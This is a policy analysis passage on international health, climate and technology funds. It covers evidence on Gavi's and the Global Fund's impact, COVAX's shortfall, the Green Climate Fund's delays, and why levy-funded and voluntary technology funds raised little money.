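Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, compared changes in vaccination coverage and child mortality in 51 eligible countries with changes in 37 somewhat richer ones that never qualified. Gavi raised DTP coverage by 12 percentage points, from a starting level of about 71%, and measles coverage by almost 9. It also prevented about 12 deaths of children under five for every 1,000 births. When they allowed for schooling, urbanisation and political rights, the effect on DTP coverage fell to about 7 points. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without Gavi. They had done so in the late 1990s, but five years is a short period over which to test that assumption.

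Shastry and Tortorice compared vaccination rates within countries as well as between them. For example, Gavi helped Senegal with a measles vaccine in 2013, but not with the tuberculosis vaccine. Between 2011 and 2015, Senegal's measles coverage rose by 5.6 points and its tuberculosis coverage by 1.8, a difference of 3.8. Gavi helped Niger with neither vaccine in those years, and coverage of both rose by 7.4 points. Comparing the two countries suggests that Gavi added 3.8 points to Senegal's measles coverage. A better health minister or a growing economy should raise coverage of both vaccines, so those effects should cancel out.

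Gavi raised vaccination coverage by about 3 percentage points, averaged across all countries and vaccines, but by 10 to 20 points for the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines, which most of these countries had not used before. The published version of the paper, *Effective Health Aid* (2025), puts the average at 2 to 5 points. According to the 2021 version, each new vaccine prevented between 0.5 and 2 child deaths per 1,000 births, and Gavi saved between 825,000 and 3.3 million lives by 2019, at a cost of $3,940 to $15,757 per life.

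These results are more consistent than they first appear, because Gavi probably added little where a government was already buying a cheap vaccine, and a lot where the vaccine was new or the country very poor. Maruta and Afoakwah (2022), in *Saving children's lives through interventions*, also found larger effects on child deaths in poorer countries. Jaupart and colleagues' estimate of 12 deaths per 1,000 looks too high for vaccines alone. Poor countries were also getting bed nets and HIV drugs in the same period, and controlling for other aid may not remove all of their effect.

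The evidence for the Global Fund is weaker because the Fund pays for many things at once, often alongside other donors. *Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund* (Yan, Korenromp and Bendavid, 2015) covers countries that were eligible between 1995 and 2010. For every $10 per person that the Fund paid each year, adult deaths fell 1.4% a year faster, and malaria deaths among young children fell 6.9% a year faster. But even the third of countries that received the most averaged only $2.68, which implies that their adult deaths fell only about 0.4% a year faster. The study found no clear effect on child deaths from all causes.

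In the countries that would later receive the most money, adult deaths were rising before the grants and fell afterwards, as we would expect if HIV treatment were working. *Health impact of external funding for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria*, a systematic review, includes a study of one district in Malawi where AIDS deaths also fell, from 6.4 to 2.7 per 1,000 people a year, after HIV drugs arrived with a Global Fund grant. Other deaths hardly changed there, so better living conditions probably don't explain the fall.

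The official totals are much larger. Gavi (2026) reports 23 million lives saved, and the Global Fund's *Key Results and Lives Saved* reports 72 million. Analysts model these figures by multiplying the number of people vaccinated or treated by the estimated effect of the vaccine or drug, then comparing the result with a world in which those people got nothing. Part of the gap arises because Gavi's estimate includes deaths that vaccines will prevent decades later, such as those from liver cancer, while Shastry and Tortorice count only deaths before the age of five.

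But the models don't show what governments would have bought for themselves, and the Global Fund's total covers the whole of the programmes it supports, including the parts others pay for. Yan and colleagues also point out that drugs may work less well in an ordinary clinic than in a trial. When David McCoy and colleagues criticised the Fund's method, *Saving Lives in Health* replied from the Fund's side that it was starting direct reviews in 25 countries, and that the global estimates missed some of the declines these reviews had found. That is a fair answer to the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't settle who should get the credit.

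### Who decides?

Critics say donors have too much control over both funds, and a recent case supports them. The United States froze its money for Gavi over thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. reportedly links to autism, although scientific bodies have repeatedly found it safe. About 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain it, because it lets clinics use cheaper vials that hold several doses. In July 2026 the United States released $600 million after Gavi agreed to work towards replacing these vaccines, according to *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The United States also insisted that none of the money go to WHO, so Gavi used other donors' money for that. Gavi said any change to its vaccines still needs its board's approval and depends on what countries want and can afford. A donor that had supplied about 13% of the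 core budget, by Dawn's account, could therefore influence which vaccines Gavi buys but not decide this alone.

Another complaint is that donors choose what to measure, and that staff may neglect whatever isn't measured. The anthropologist Katerini Storeng reported in 2014 that the Gates Foundation's preference for quick, countable results had made it hard for others in Gavi to argue for spending on nurses, clinics and management. However, Shastry and Tortorice found that coverage of vaccines Gavi did not fund rose in the same years, and that deaths from unrelated causes did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that Gavi's vaccines drew staff and money away from other care, though it doesn't prove that health systems got stronger.

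Drug companies sit on the boards of Gavi and the Global Fund and also sell to both, which creates a conflict of interest. Médecins Sans Frontières calculated in 2015 that a full set of childhood vaccines cost the poorest countries 68 times as much as in 2001. Most of the rise came from adding vaccines against more diseases, and the price of the five-in-one vaccine fell from $3.60 a dose in 2004 to $1.20 in 2020. Gavi also has rules to keep board members out of decisions in which they have an interest. These are reasonable answers to the concern about drug companies' influence, but they don't show that the newer vaccines had to cost as much as they did.

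The Global Fund's worst crisis was over theft, after its inspector general found around 2010 that about $34 million of the roughly $13 billion it had spent had been misused. The Fund had published the findings itself, but several donors suspended payments, and in 2011 it cancelled a funding round. It recovered after tightening its financial checks. Searching hard for fraud and reporting it can easily make a fund seem more corrupt than others that don't search.

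### Why COVAX ran out of doses

Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries could buy doses through it with their own money, while donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the most vulnerable 20% of people in each country.

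COVAX was meant to let countries share the risk of backing a vaccine that failed. Suppose each vaccine in development has a one in three chance of success. A country that orders only one will probably get nothing. If a pool orders nine, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁹, or about 97%. A pool can also bargain for lower prices and send early doses to health workers everywhere before anyone vaccinates healthy young adults.

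But a rich country could order several vaccines by itself and still get doses early. COVAX had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade ban, so governments lost little by ordering separately. Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that by mid-November 2020, rich countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved just over half of the 7.5 billion doses ordered in advance. Many of these countries also joined COVAX, as insurance or to help pay for other countries' doses.

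COVAX could not order vaccines as quickly as rich countries did. Donors had pledged only about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020, and most of the rest came in 2021, after other buyers had reserved the earliest doses. The United States ordered 100 million doses from Moderna in August 2020. COVAX signed with the company nine months later, and most of the doses it ordered were not due until 2022.

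COVAX therefore relied heavily on the Serum Institute in India, which had a licence to make AstraZeneca's cheap vaccine. In March 2021, a huge wave of infections there led the government to hold back exports. COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum and was expecting up to 90 million more by the end of April. Exports to COVAX resumed only in November. The European Union had also introduced export controls, and the US government had given American vaccine makers first claim on some supplies that manufacturers elsewhere needed.

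By the end of 2021 COVAX had shipped a little over 900 million doses, less than half its goal, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose from any source. Many of the doses were donations from rich countries that had bought too many. Some arrived close to their expiry date, and poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled the effect of the shortfall and estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries that year if every country had reached the 20% target.

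COVAX eventually delivered almost two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023. By then demand had collapsed, and companies kept large advance payments for doses that countries no longer wanted.

Gavi had the consultancy Itad review COVAX's early work. Itad credited COVAX with starting quickly, but found that its design had assumed much more cooperation from rich countries than they gave, and that serving countries that paid for their own vaccines had made COVAX more complicated. In 2022 Open Consultants evaluated the wider partnership to which COVAX belonged and found that poorer countries had too little say in it. More say would probably have improved deliveries, since health ministries could have warned that they lacked freezers or staff, but it would not have produced more vaccine in early 2021.

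### Sharing the recipe

Another way to ease a shortage is to help more companies make the product. In 2021 WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that negotiates licences for medicines, set up a technology transfer hub in South Africa for mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer sold. Neither company agreed to share its methods, so scientists at Afrigen, a small firm in Cape Town, used public information to copy Moderna's vaccine. They had made it on a laboratory scale by early 2022. Moderna had promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so Afrigen could work without being sued, but its scientists still had to work out things that Moderna's engineers already knew.

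The hub later trained manufacturers in about 15 countries, but it had no approved vaccine in time to help with the pandemic. The investment may still prove useful, because the same equipment can make vaccines against other diseases, but factories need orders between emergencies to keep their staff and maintain standards.

The Medicines Patent Pool has done better with pills. It persuades companies to license their patented drugs, then lets generic manufacturers make them for poorer countries if they meet quality rules and, in some cases, pay royalties. The economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that a licence from the pool raised generics' share of a drug's purchases by about 7 percentage points. By 2023 the Global Fund could buy a year's supply of the standard HIV treatment, which includes a drug licensed through the pool, for less than $45 per person. Competing manufacturers and a large, reliable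 buyer both helped lower the price.

A competent generic company can usually work out how to make a pill once it has the legal right. A vaccine is much harder to copy because regulators judge the manufacturing process as well as the product, and the people who run the plant hold much of the necessary knowledge. Even for pills, a licence takes time to increase supply. The pool obtained licences for two COVID-19 drugs in late 2021, but demand had fallen by the time much of the generic supply was ready.

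These cases suggest why the same organisation could succeed with childhood vaccines and struggle with COVID-19. When manufacturers can expand output, a fund's money leads to more doses, and its steady orders may bring in new manufacturers and lower the price for everyone. When output is fixed for the next year, as it may also be for frontier compute, more money mostly changes who gets the product. A fund then has to outbid rich governments, many of which are its donors, or persuade them to wait. COVAX might have done much better if it had entered the pandemic with cash and with contracts ready with factories in several countries. Even then, a contract would not have stopped a frightened government from blocking exports.

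### The 2025 replenishments

Both funds depend on voluntary pledges, and in 2025 both received far less than they asked for. Gavi raised just over $9 billion for 2026 to 2030 at a summit in Brussels in June, against a target of $11.9 billion, according to Devex's *Gavi pledges fall short about $2.9B as US pulls out*. Donor Tracker's *Beyond the headline* (2026) reports that only about $6 billion of that was new pledges and the rest was money carried over from earlier ones. At the summit, Kennedy confirmed that the United States would stop its support.

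The Global Fund's round ended at $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion. The United States surprised many people by pledging $4.6 billion, though this was less than the $6 billion it pledged three years earlier. France cut its contribution by 58%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. Total pledges fell 14% from the previous round, according to the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026). Total aid from rich countries fell 23% in 2025, so the Fund lost less than many other recipients.

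| | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026–2030 | Three-year round |
| Target | $11.9 billion | $18 billion |
| Raised | Just over $9 billion | $12.64 billion |
| Share of target | About 76% | 70% |

Donors have also become slower to pay what they pledge. By March 2026 the Global Fund had received 86% of the money pledged in its 2022 round, compared with 92% and 95% at the same stage of the previous two rounds. In 2025 it had already cut $1.43 billion from grants under way. Countries had planned around that money, so a late payment can do more damage than a smaller pledge paid on time.

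Gavi's finances have improved a little. By July 2026 it had secured $9.3 billion towards a reduced budget of $10.2 billion, though donors had signed agreements for only $2.7 billion of this. Its board kept the goal of vaccinating 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths by 2030 (Gavi, 2026). In October the Global Fund's board approved a separate channel for donations restricted to malaria (Global Fund, 2026). This may attract donors who would otherwise give nothing, but it also gives donors more control over what countries can buy.

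The Global Fund has allocated $10.78 billion to countries for the next three years, concentrating on the poorest. It plans to end grants for 61 disease programmes in 35 countries, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Dybul, who takes over early in 2027, thinks there are only 12 to 18 months to get these handovers right. Countries that left Gavi mostly coped, but they left because their incomes had grown, and their own payments had been rising for years. Some countries now leaving the Global Fund will have had much less time to prepare.

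## Why has the Green Climate Fund been slow?

The Green Climate Fund (GCF) has a much less definite job than a vaccine fund, which buys something with a known price and a well-tested effect. Governments agreed in 2010, under the UN climate convention, to create the fund to help developing countries cut greenhouse gas emissions and cope with a changing climate. Its founding document sets the goal of promoting a "paradigm shift" towards cleaner and more resilient economies. It pays for things as different as power plants, flood warnings and forest protection. It has its own staff in South Korea, and the World Bank holds its money.

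The Fund approved its first projects in 2015. By early 2026 donors had pledged $30.0 billion, and the board had approved $20.2 billion for 352 projects in 134 countries, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026). Those projects had received only $6.6 billion.

### From an idea to a payment

Suppose a public bank in an African country wants to use money from the Fund to lend to farmers for solar irrigation pumps. It first needs a letter from the government office that deals with the Fund, saying that the government does not object. A project in several countries needs a letter from each country.

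The bank must also gain accreditation by convincing the Fund that it can look after money and avoid harming people or the environment. This could take up to three years (Mersie, 2025, *GCF board approves record $1.2B in funding and accreditation overhaul*). A bank that doesn't want to wait can ask an accredited organisation, such as a UN agency, to run the project instead.

The applicant then submits a short outline, followed by a full proposal. The Fund's staff and a panel of outside experts review the proposal against six criteria, including the country's needs and the project's potential to bring about the paradigm shift. The board then decides whether to approve it. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *A Synthesis Study on the Green Climate Fund* (2025) reports that, in the past, it took more than two years on average to get from outline to board decision.

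After the board approves funding, the Fund and the bank negotiate a contract that sets the conditions for payment. As of July 2024, the first payment had arrived an average of 542 days after the board's approval.

| Stage | Time in the past | Since the recent reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Up to three years | Target of nine months |
| Outline to board decision | Over two years on average | Target of nine months |
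| Board decision to first payment | 542 days on average | 70% of projects approved in 2025 signed their contract within six months |

A bank that took these steps one after another could have waited more than six years for its first payment. A UN agency that was already accredited would have waited about three and a half years.

### How far behind are the payments?

The Fund has paid out about a third of what it has approved, but this makes it look slower than it is. The approvals include $3.25 billion from 2025, little of which it could be expected to have paid yet. The yearly totals in Climate Funds Update (2026), a guide to the Fund by the climate finance analyst Liane Schalatek, give a fairer measure. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid out $6.2 billion. Its approvals had reached that total by about the middle of 2020, so payments were running roughly five and a half years behind approvals.

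Much of this gap is unavoidable because projects take years to build. If a project gets its first money 18 months after approval and then receives equal sums over six years, the average dollar arrives four and a half years after approval. Cutting the first wait to six months would help, but the average dollar would still take three and a half years to arrive.

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. People sometimes judge the Fund against this figure, but it was never the Fund's budget. Countries could also count aid between governments, lending by development banks, and private investment attracted by public money. The Fund was meant to be one channel among many, so a donor could do its full share without giving the Fund anything. Developed countries reached the goal two years late, in 2022, and have now exceeded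 it three years in a row, according to OneStop ESG. The Fund's approvals in 2025 equalled about 3% of the $100 billion.

### A divided board

The board has 24 members, half representing developed countries and half representing developing countries. Until 2019 it could act only by consensus. In July 2018 the board spent much of a meeting arguing about the agenda and approved none of the 11 projects waiting for a decision, which were worth almost $1 billion. The executive director resigned the same week. The board then agreed to allow votes when consensus fails, but a proposal needs a four-fifths majority to pass.

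Many of the members' arguments are about what kind of fund this should be, including how much private money each project should attract, how much funding should go through local organisations, and whether the Fund should buy shares in companies. Some members from developing countries worry that it is turning into a bank. These disputes held up the plan for 2020 to 2023, which the board approved only in November 2020. In 2014 the Fund borrowed a set of environmental safeguards from the World Bank Group, intending to replace them with its own within three years, but it is still using them.

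The Global Environment Facility, which serves the same climate convention, breaks deadlocks differently. If its council cannot agree, a proposal needs the support of 60% of member countries and of donors that have given 60% of the money, so the largest donors can block a decision together. Developing countries wanted a new fund partly to escape that arrangement, and they have resisted any link between contributions and votes at the Green Climate Fund. But the Facility's council normally decides by consensus too, and equal voting has not stopped the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund from working.

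The board's quarrels probably explain only a small part of the delay to a typical project. The board meets about three times a year, so a missed decision usually delays a project by about four months. In October 2018, three months after the failed meeting, members approved projects worth more than $1 billion. The quarrels may have done more harm by leaving staff and applicants without clear rules.

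### What should the Fund pay for?

The most important rule the Green Climate Fund lacks is one for comparing projects by cost. The Multilateral Fund could compare projects by the price of eliminating a kilogram of CFCs. The Green Climate Fund can do something similar for power plants, using tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no such unit for protection against floods or drought.

Incremental cost is also harder to apply. Suppose a town has no storm drains. Drains built for past rainfall would cost $8 million, and drains built for the heavier rain that scientists expect would cost $10 million. The incremental cost due to climate change is $2 million, but a $2 million grant is useless to a town that cannot find the other $8 million. A $10 million grant would get the drains built, but would mostly pay for ordinary development. The board considered a policy on incremental costs in 2019 but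 did not approve it, and work on the subject stalled after 2021.

Applicants therefore have to argue each case from scratch. Local organisations told the evaluators that a project's likely impact and its link to climate change were among the hardest things to prove, because the organisations lacked the data. In 2021 the expert panel held back several adaptation proposals, which annoyed some board members. A year later the board agreed that applicants could rely on the best information available, including local and traditional knowledge. The lack of an agreed unit probably explains much of the time projects take to get approved, but little of the delay after approval.

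### Weak ministries or difficult rules?

Some of the delay comes from recipient countries. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit found good evidence of delays when governments change, when officials who must sign agreements leave, and when small island states have hardly any qualified people to hire. The first payment took an average of 581 days in Africa and 411 days in Eastern Europe, the fastest region. But even if weaker administration caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 30% of Africa's wait.

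Expert advice can help a weak ministry, but it cannot replace capital. The Climate Technology Centre and Network, which governments set up under the same convention in 2010, gives developing countries free help with choosing and planning technologies. A typical request gets up to about $250,000 worth of expert work. The Centre might design a good programme of efficient cold stores for a country's farmers, but the ministry would have to find someone else to pay for building them. If it turned to the Green Climate Fund, it would face all the steps described above. The Fund has also approved about $750 million in grants for advice and training.

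Accreditation is a serious obstacle for local organisations. They make up two thirds of accredited bodies but run only 87 of the 336 projects the Fund had approved by late 2025, with about a fifth of the money. Fewer than half of all accredited bodies had ever had a project approved. But accreditation cannot explain why projects run by big development banks and UN agencies are slow, since most of these organisations were accredited years ago.

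More generally, the Fund adds its own rules to those its partners already follow. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, a briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty, gives this as one cause of delay. It also reports that projects have been held up because the Fund has had to negotiate immunity from lawsuits with one country after another. UN bodies generally have such immunity in national courts, but the Green Climate Fund is not part of the UN or the World Bank. The Multilateral Fund avoided the problem because the ozone treaty's members gave it immunity.

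The Fund's aims also conflict. It is supposed to let governments choose projects and to attract private investors, who want quick decisions and often spread their money over several countries. Each of those governments must agree, though some may never see a project. First payments took an average of 796 days for multi-country projects, compared with 511 for projects in a single country. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), a statement by civil society and Indigenous groups, attributes many delays to private-sector programmes that promised unrealistic amounts of outside investment, which then delayed their contracts.

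### Donors who change their minds

The United States promised the Fund $3 billion in 2014 and paid $1 billion before Donald Trump first took office. His administration withheld the rest. Joe Biden's administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and promised $3 billion more for 2024 to 2027. In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid from the two pledges. Other donors have pledged $10.64 billion for 2024 to 2027, so the American $3 billion would have raised the total by 28%.

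In January 2026 the United States left the Fund and gave up its board seat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country would no longer pay for "radical organizations", as Argus Media reported. The US government is also leaving the climate convention, and only the convention's members can sit on the board, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention to get the seat back.

A signed agreement does not always stop a donor from cutting its contribution. In May 2026 the United Kingdom told the Fund that it would reduce its contribution for the current period from £1.62 billion, the amount it had signed for, to £815 million. The GCF Observer Network says no donor had done this before. The pledge total of $30.0 billion predates the cut, which will lower it by about $1 billion.

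Uncertain income has limited how much the Fund can approve. Donors may take up to nine years to pay their pledges, and in 2022 the Fund ran short of money it could commit. Approvals fell to $1.42 billion, from $2.9 billion the year before. The $2 billion that the United States still owed from 2014 would have more than covered the drop.

A shortage of money does not explain why approved projects wait. At the end of March 2026 the Fund had $12.1 billion in cash, nearly twice the total it had ever paid to projects. It had already committed most of this to projects and other expenses, and was waiting for contracts, reports or construction before paying it out. More reliable donors would have given the Fund a larger portfolio, but probably wouldn't have started the average project much sooner.

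### Is it getting faster?

The Fund could have spent its money faster by choosing easier projects. Its board has said it will accept considerable risk where the possible benefits are large, and about 12% of approved money goes into equity, including investments in young companies that may fail. Projects like these take time to arrange.

This is a reasonable defence of some delays, but small, low-risk projects have been slow too. In 2017 the Fund created a simplified process for them, at first for grants and loans of up to $10 million. Charities that had used it said it was neither fast nor simple, according to Devex's *Why the Green Climate Fund's simplified approvals aren't that simple*. The evaluators also found it had saved very little time, because applicants still had to meet most of the same requirements.

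Recent reforms go further. Since 2024 the Fund has promised to take projects from outline to board decision in nine months on average, and its staff have reported meeting the targets. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, accreditation covers fewer standards and no longer expires. The Fund will check the standards dropped from accreditation when it reviews each project, so some of the work may simply move to a later stage. In October 2026, partners signed contracts for ten projects at the same board meeting that approved them, according to the Fund's *GCF advances 10 newly approved climate projects towards implementation* (2026).

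Payments have not yet sped up. The Fund paid out about $1.0 billion in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, and expects to pay $1.1 to $1.2 billion in 2026. It approved more than $3 billion in each of the last two years, so the amount waiting to be paid is still growing. Signing contracts earlier should speed up payments, but it is too soon to see much effect.

It is also too soon to say how much the projects have achieved. The Fund forecasts that those it had approved by early 2026 will prevent 3.3 billion tonnes of emissions and help 1.6 billion people. At the end of 2025, the Fund's Independent Evaluation Unit still considered the evidence of results incomplete, partly because so many projects were at an early stage. The unit's full review is due at the first board meeting of 2027, before donors decide how much to pledge for 2028 to 2031.

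## Why did several technology funds never get the money they were designed for?

The Green Climate Fund has more cash than it can quickly spend, but several other technology funds had hundreds of applicants and very little money. Some relied on voluntary contributions for technology in general, which few rich countries wanted to make. Others relied on levies on users, most of whom found that they didn't have to pay.

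### The fund agreed at Vienna

In August 1979, more than 4,000 people from 142 countries met in Vienna for a UN conference on science and technology for development. Developing countries wanted a fund that would help them build their own laboratories and technical institutions instead of buying finished technology from abroad. Francisco Sagasti, a Peruvian policy analyst who later helped design the permanent version of the fund, writes in *Reflections on the United Nations Conference on Science and Technology for Development* that developing countries asked for $2 billion for 1985 and $4 billion for 1990. They wanted much of this to come from assessed contributions based on the imbalance in trade in technology-intensive goods. A country that sold poorer countries much more machinery and electronics than it bought from them would have paid the most.

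Western countries would accept only voluntary contributions, paid through the UN Development Programme (UNDP) for specific projects. The Soviet Union and its allies saw no need for a new fund. The conference settled on a voluntary interim fund of $250 million for 1980 and 1981, while experts worked out a permanent arrangement.

At a pledging conference in March 1980, governments promised the UN fund for science and technology between $40 million and $50 million. Italy offered $8 million to $9 million, and the Netherlands, Canada and the Scandinavian countries also pledged money, according to Physics Today's *UN fund for science and technology* (1981). France and the United Kingdom made no pledges, and West Germany preferred to support particular projects under a separate arrangement. The United States offered to match 20% of what others gave, but more than a year later it had committed nothing.

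The American position was uncertain from the start. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked President Jimmy Carter to let the delegation offer up to $25 million a year for two years. Under the conditions in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1979), the fund must not duplicate other programmes, other donors (including oil exporters) must pay a fair share, and Congress must be broadly favourable. Carter approved other recommendations in the memo but did not mark a choice on this one. By 1981 President Ronald Reagan was cutting much larger programmes, and the fund's director thought pressing his administration "might be counterproductive". *World Conference on Science, June 26 to July 1, 1999* (Knezo, 1999) reports that the United States later adopted the policy that the UN should introduce projects to outside investors and not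 pay for them itself.

By 1983 the fund had received about $40 million, or 16% of its target, in twice the planned time. The STEPS Centre's *UN Vienna Conference on S&T for Development* blames the shortfall on countries that did not honour their pledges. But the fund received close to what donors had pledged in 1980, so the main problem seems to have been that they pledged so little.

By May 1981 the fund's professional staff of ten had received 850 proposals and approved 44, including a technical dictionary for Ethiopia and a forecasting unit in Mexico. Spending was slow at first. The United Nations Development Programme's *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements* (1982) puts the fund's income for 1981 at $17.9 million and its spending at $5.7 million. At the end of the year it had $18.1 million left but had already promised $23.9 million to projects.

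### Why donors held back

Opponents of the fund argued, reasonably, that the UNDP already did this job, because governments that wanted science projects could ask it to pay for them. The 850 proposals suggest that the UNDP was leaving some demand unmet, though almost any new source of money attracts applications.

The early 1980s were also a bad time to ask for money. The UNDP spent $133 million more than it received in 1981, but its income that year was still $804 million, about 45 times the interim fund's. Hard times can explain why donors gave less than $250 million, but probably not why they gave so much less.

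A better explanation is that donors could not tell what their money would pay for, whereas donors to Gavi could say how many children theirs would vaccinate. Standke (1981), in *Die schwierige Umsetzung eines Entwicklungsfaktors in Politik*, argued that "science and technology" was too abstract unless governments broke it down into fields such as energy, health and food. The conference's programme was so general that UN agencies could relabel their existing work to fit it. Sagasti, who wanted the fund to succeed, also complained that it lacked focus in choosing projects.

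Developing countries also had little to bargain with in the negotiations over the Vienna fund. In the ozone negotiations, India and China could stay out of the treaty and go on making CFCs, which would have hurt the countries they were asking for money. Rich countries would suffer no similar harm if the Vienna fund stayed empty. Sagasti describes how developing countries gave way on the fund's size, its management and assessed contributions, hoping that rich countries would respond with generous voluntary contributions. He calls the level of contributions a "mockery" of the negotiations.

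The permanent fund did no better. In December 1981 the General Assembly agreed that contributions to it should also be voluntary, and noted its experts' advice that the fund needed $200 million a year, according to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Financing System for Science and Technology for Development*. Representatives of 19 developing countries visited oil exporters and Western governments to ask for money, but received none. They had hoped to copy the International Fund for Agricultural Development, in which those two groups gave most of the money in equal shares. In 1985 the UN General Assembly called for another pledging conference. The fund closed at the end of 1986, and what remained went into a new trust fund, according to UIA's *United Nations Fund for Science and Technology for Development (UNFSTD)*.

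### A technology bank with little money

Thirty years later, governments tried again on a much smaller scale. At a UN conference in Istanbul in 2011, the least developed countries won support for a technology bank, and the Sustainable Development Goals later set a 2017 deadline for it to be working. The General Assembly created the UN Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries in December 2016, and it opened in Gebze, near Istanbul, in 2018. Its staff assess which technologies a country needs, help set up national science academies and give researchers access to journals, but the bank does not lend money.

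The Assembly gave the Bank a charter but did not require anyone to fund it. Turkey, the host, promised $2 million a year for the first five years and provided a building. Divided equally among the 47 countries then classed as least developed, the money came to about $43,000 each per year. That might pay for a study of a country's needs, but not for much of what the study recommended. Norway, India and a few poorer countries also contributed, but most of the largest donors did not.

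Governments rarely explain why they don't fund something. Several UN agencies already advised poor countries on technology, so some donors probably thought the Bank duplicated existing work, as they had thought about the Vienna fund. The development goal of getting the Bank working may also have been too easy to meet, since governments could claim to have done so once it had an office and a staff.

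The Bank has survived by keeping its work small. In 2020, for example, it joined other UN bodies in helping manufacturers in developing countries make protective equipment and ventilators. Such advice can be useful, but countries still have to find the money for factories and equipment elsewhere.

### A charge that buyers could leave out

A fund financed by a user levy should not have to ask governments for gifts every few years. The Digital Solidarity Fund, which opened in Geneva in 2005, was an early attempt to use such a levy for technology. Abdoulaye Wade, the president of Senegal, had proposed the fund to help poorer countries get computers and internet access. Contracts to sell computers or software to a city or ministry would require the supplier to give 1% of the price to the fund.

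Suppose a city buys computers for €1 million, and the supplier expects a profit of €50,000. The charge would be €10,000, or a fifth of the profit. Suppliers would try to recover this by raising their prices, so the city would probably pay part of it.

Cities and ministries could leave the clause out of their contracts, and almost all did. A few local and national governments supported the scheme, but the countries that bought most of the world's computers did not adopt it. A UN summit in Tunis welcomed the fund in 2005, but only as a voluntary scheme. The fund raised a few million dollars, mostly in founding gifts, and closed within about five years.

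### When the price collapses

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received money from a compulsory levy on carbon credits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, projects that cut emissions in developing countries could earn these credits, which companies and governments in richer countries bought to help meet their own emissions limits. The UN body that issued the credits kept 2% of them for the fund, and the World Bank sold that share. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt from the levy.

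The climate convention's secretariat estimated in 2007 that this would raise between $80 million and $300 million a year from 2008 to 2012. But most buyers of the credits were companies covered by the European Union's emissions limits. The recession reduced their emissions, so they needed fewer credits, while developing countries kept producing more. The EU also restricted which credits companies could use. The price of a credit fell from over €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012.

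The levy has raised about $200 million, mostly before prices collapsed. The Adaptation Fund now depends mainly on donors, and in 2024 they pledged less than half of the $300 million it had asked for.

The income from a levy depends on four things:

income = rate × price × quantity sold × share of sales on which users pay

Suppose a fund charges 2% on a product that sells 100 million units a year. At $20 each, total sales are $2 billion, and the fund receives $40 million if everyone pays. If the price falls to $1, the fund receives $2 million. It also receives $2 million if the price stays at $20 but users pay on only 5% of sales.

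| | Price of $20 | Price of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% charge, paid on all sales | $40 million | $2 million |
| 2% charge, paid on 5% of sales | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Fixed charge of $0.40, paid on all sales | $40 million | $40 million, if sales hold up |

A fixed charge protects the fund if the product's price falls. But a $0.40 charge is 2% of the price of a $20 product and 40% of the price of a $1 product, which would probably reduce sales. Fixed charges therefore work best when they are small and the price is fairly stable.

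### Seed companies with other options

The plant treaty's levy failed for a different reason. The treaty, which took effect in 2004, gives plant breeders easy access to seeds and other plant material from 35 food crops and 29 kinds of forage. By 2023, more than 1.3 million samples were available. A breeder who takes a sample signs a standard contract and may later have to pay a share of sales into the Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports farmers in developing countries who conserve and use crop diversity.

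The fund began work in 2009 but did not receive its first payment from a user until 2018. By 2022 users had paid a total of $391,721, according to *Compilation of lessons learned from other international funding mechanisms* (Switzer, Morgera and colleagues, 2023). This was 1.26% of the fund's income, which implies a total income of about $31 million. Governments and other donors gave almost all the rest, including a contribution from Norway equal to 0.1% of its national seed sales.

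A company has to pay only if it sells a product that contains material from the shared collection and restricts others from using that product for research and breeding, for example with a patent. It can then pay either the normal rate of 0.77% of its sales of that product or an alternative rate of 0.5% of its sales of all products from the same crop.

A hypothetical company that sells $10 million of a patented wheat variety and $40 million of other wheat seed each year would pay $77,000 a year at the normal rate and $250,000 under the alternative. The alternative is cheaper only if the patented variety makes up more than about 65% of the company's wheat sales, so few large seed companies would have reason to choose it.

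The company may also be able to avoid paying. Payment is optional if it protects the variety with plant breeders' rights, which stop competitors from selling the variety but let them use it to breed new ones. Or the company can keep the patent and get its breeding material from a private collection or a country outside the treaty. The treaty's payment rules also don't cover some of the most valuable crops, such as soybeans and coffee.

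A new plant variety can take many years to reach farmers, which explains some of the delay but not why companies avoid the shared collection. Where payments are optional, a company that pays when its rivals don't makes its own seed less competitive, so each company has reason to wait for the others.

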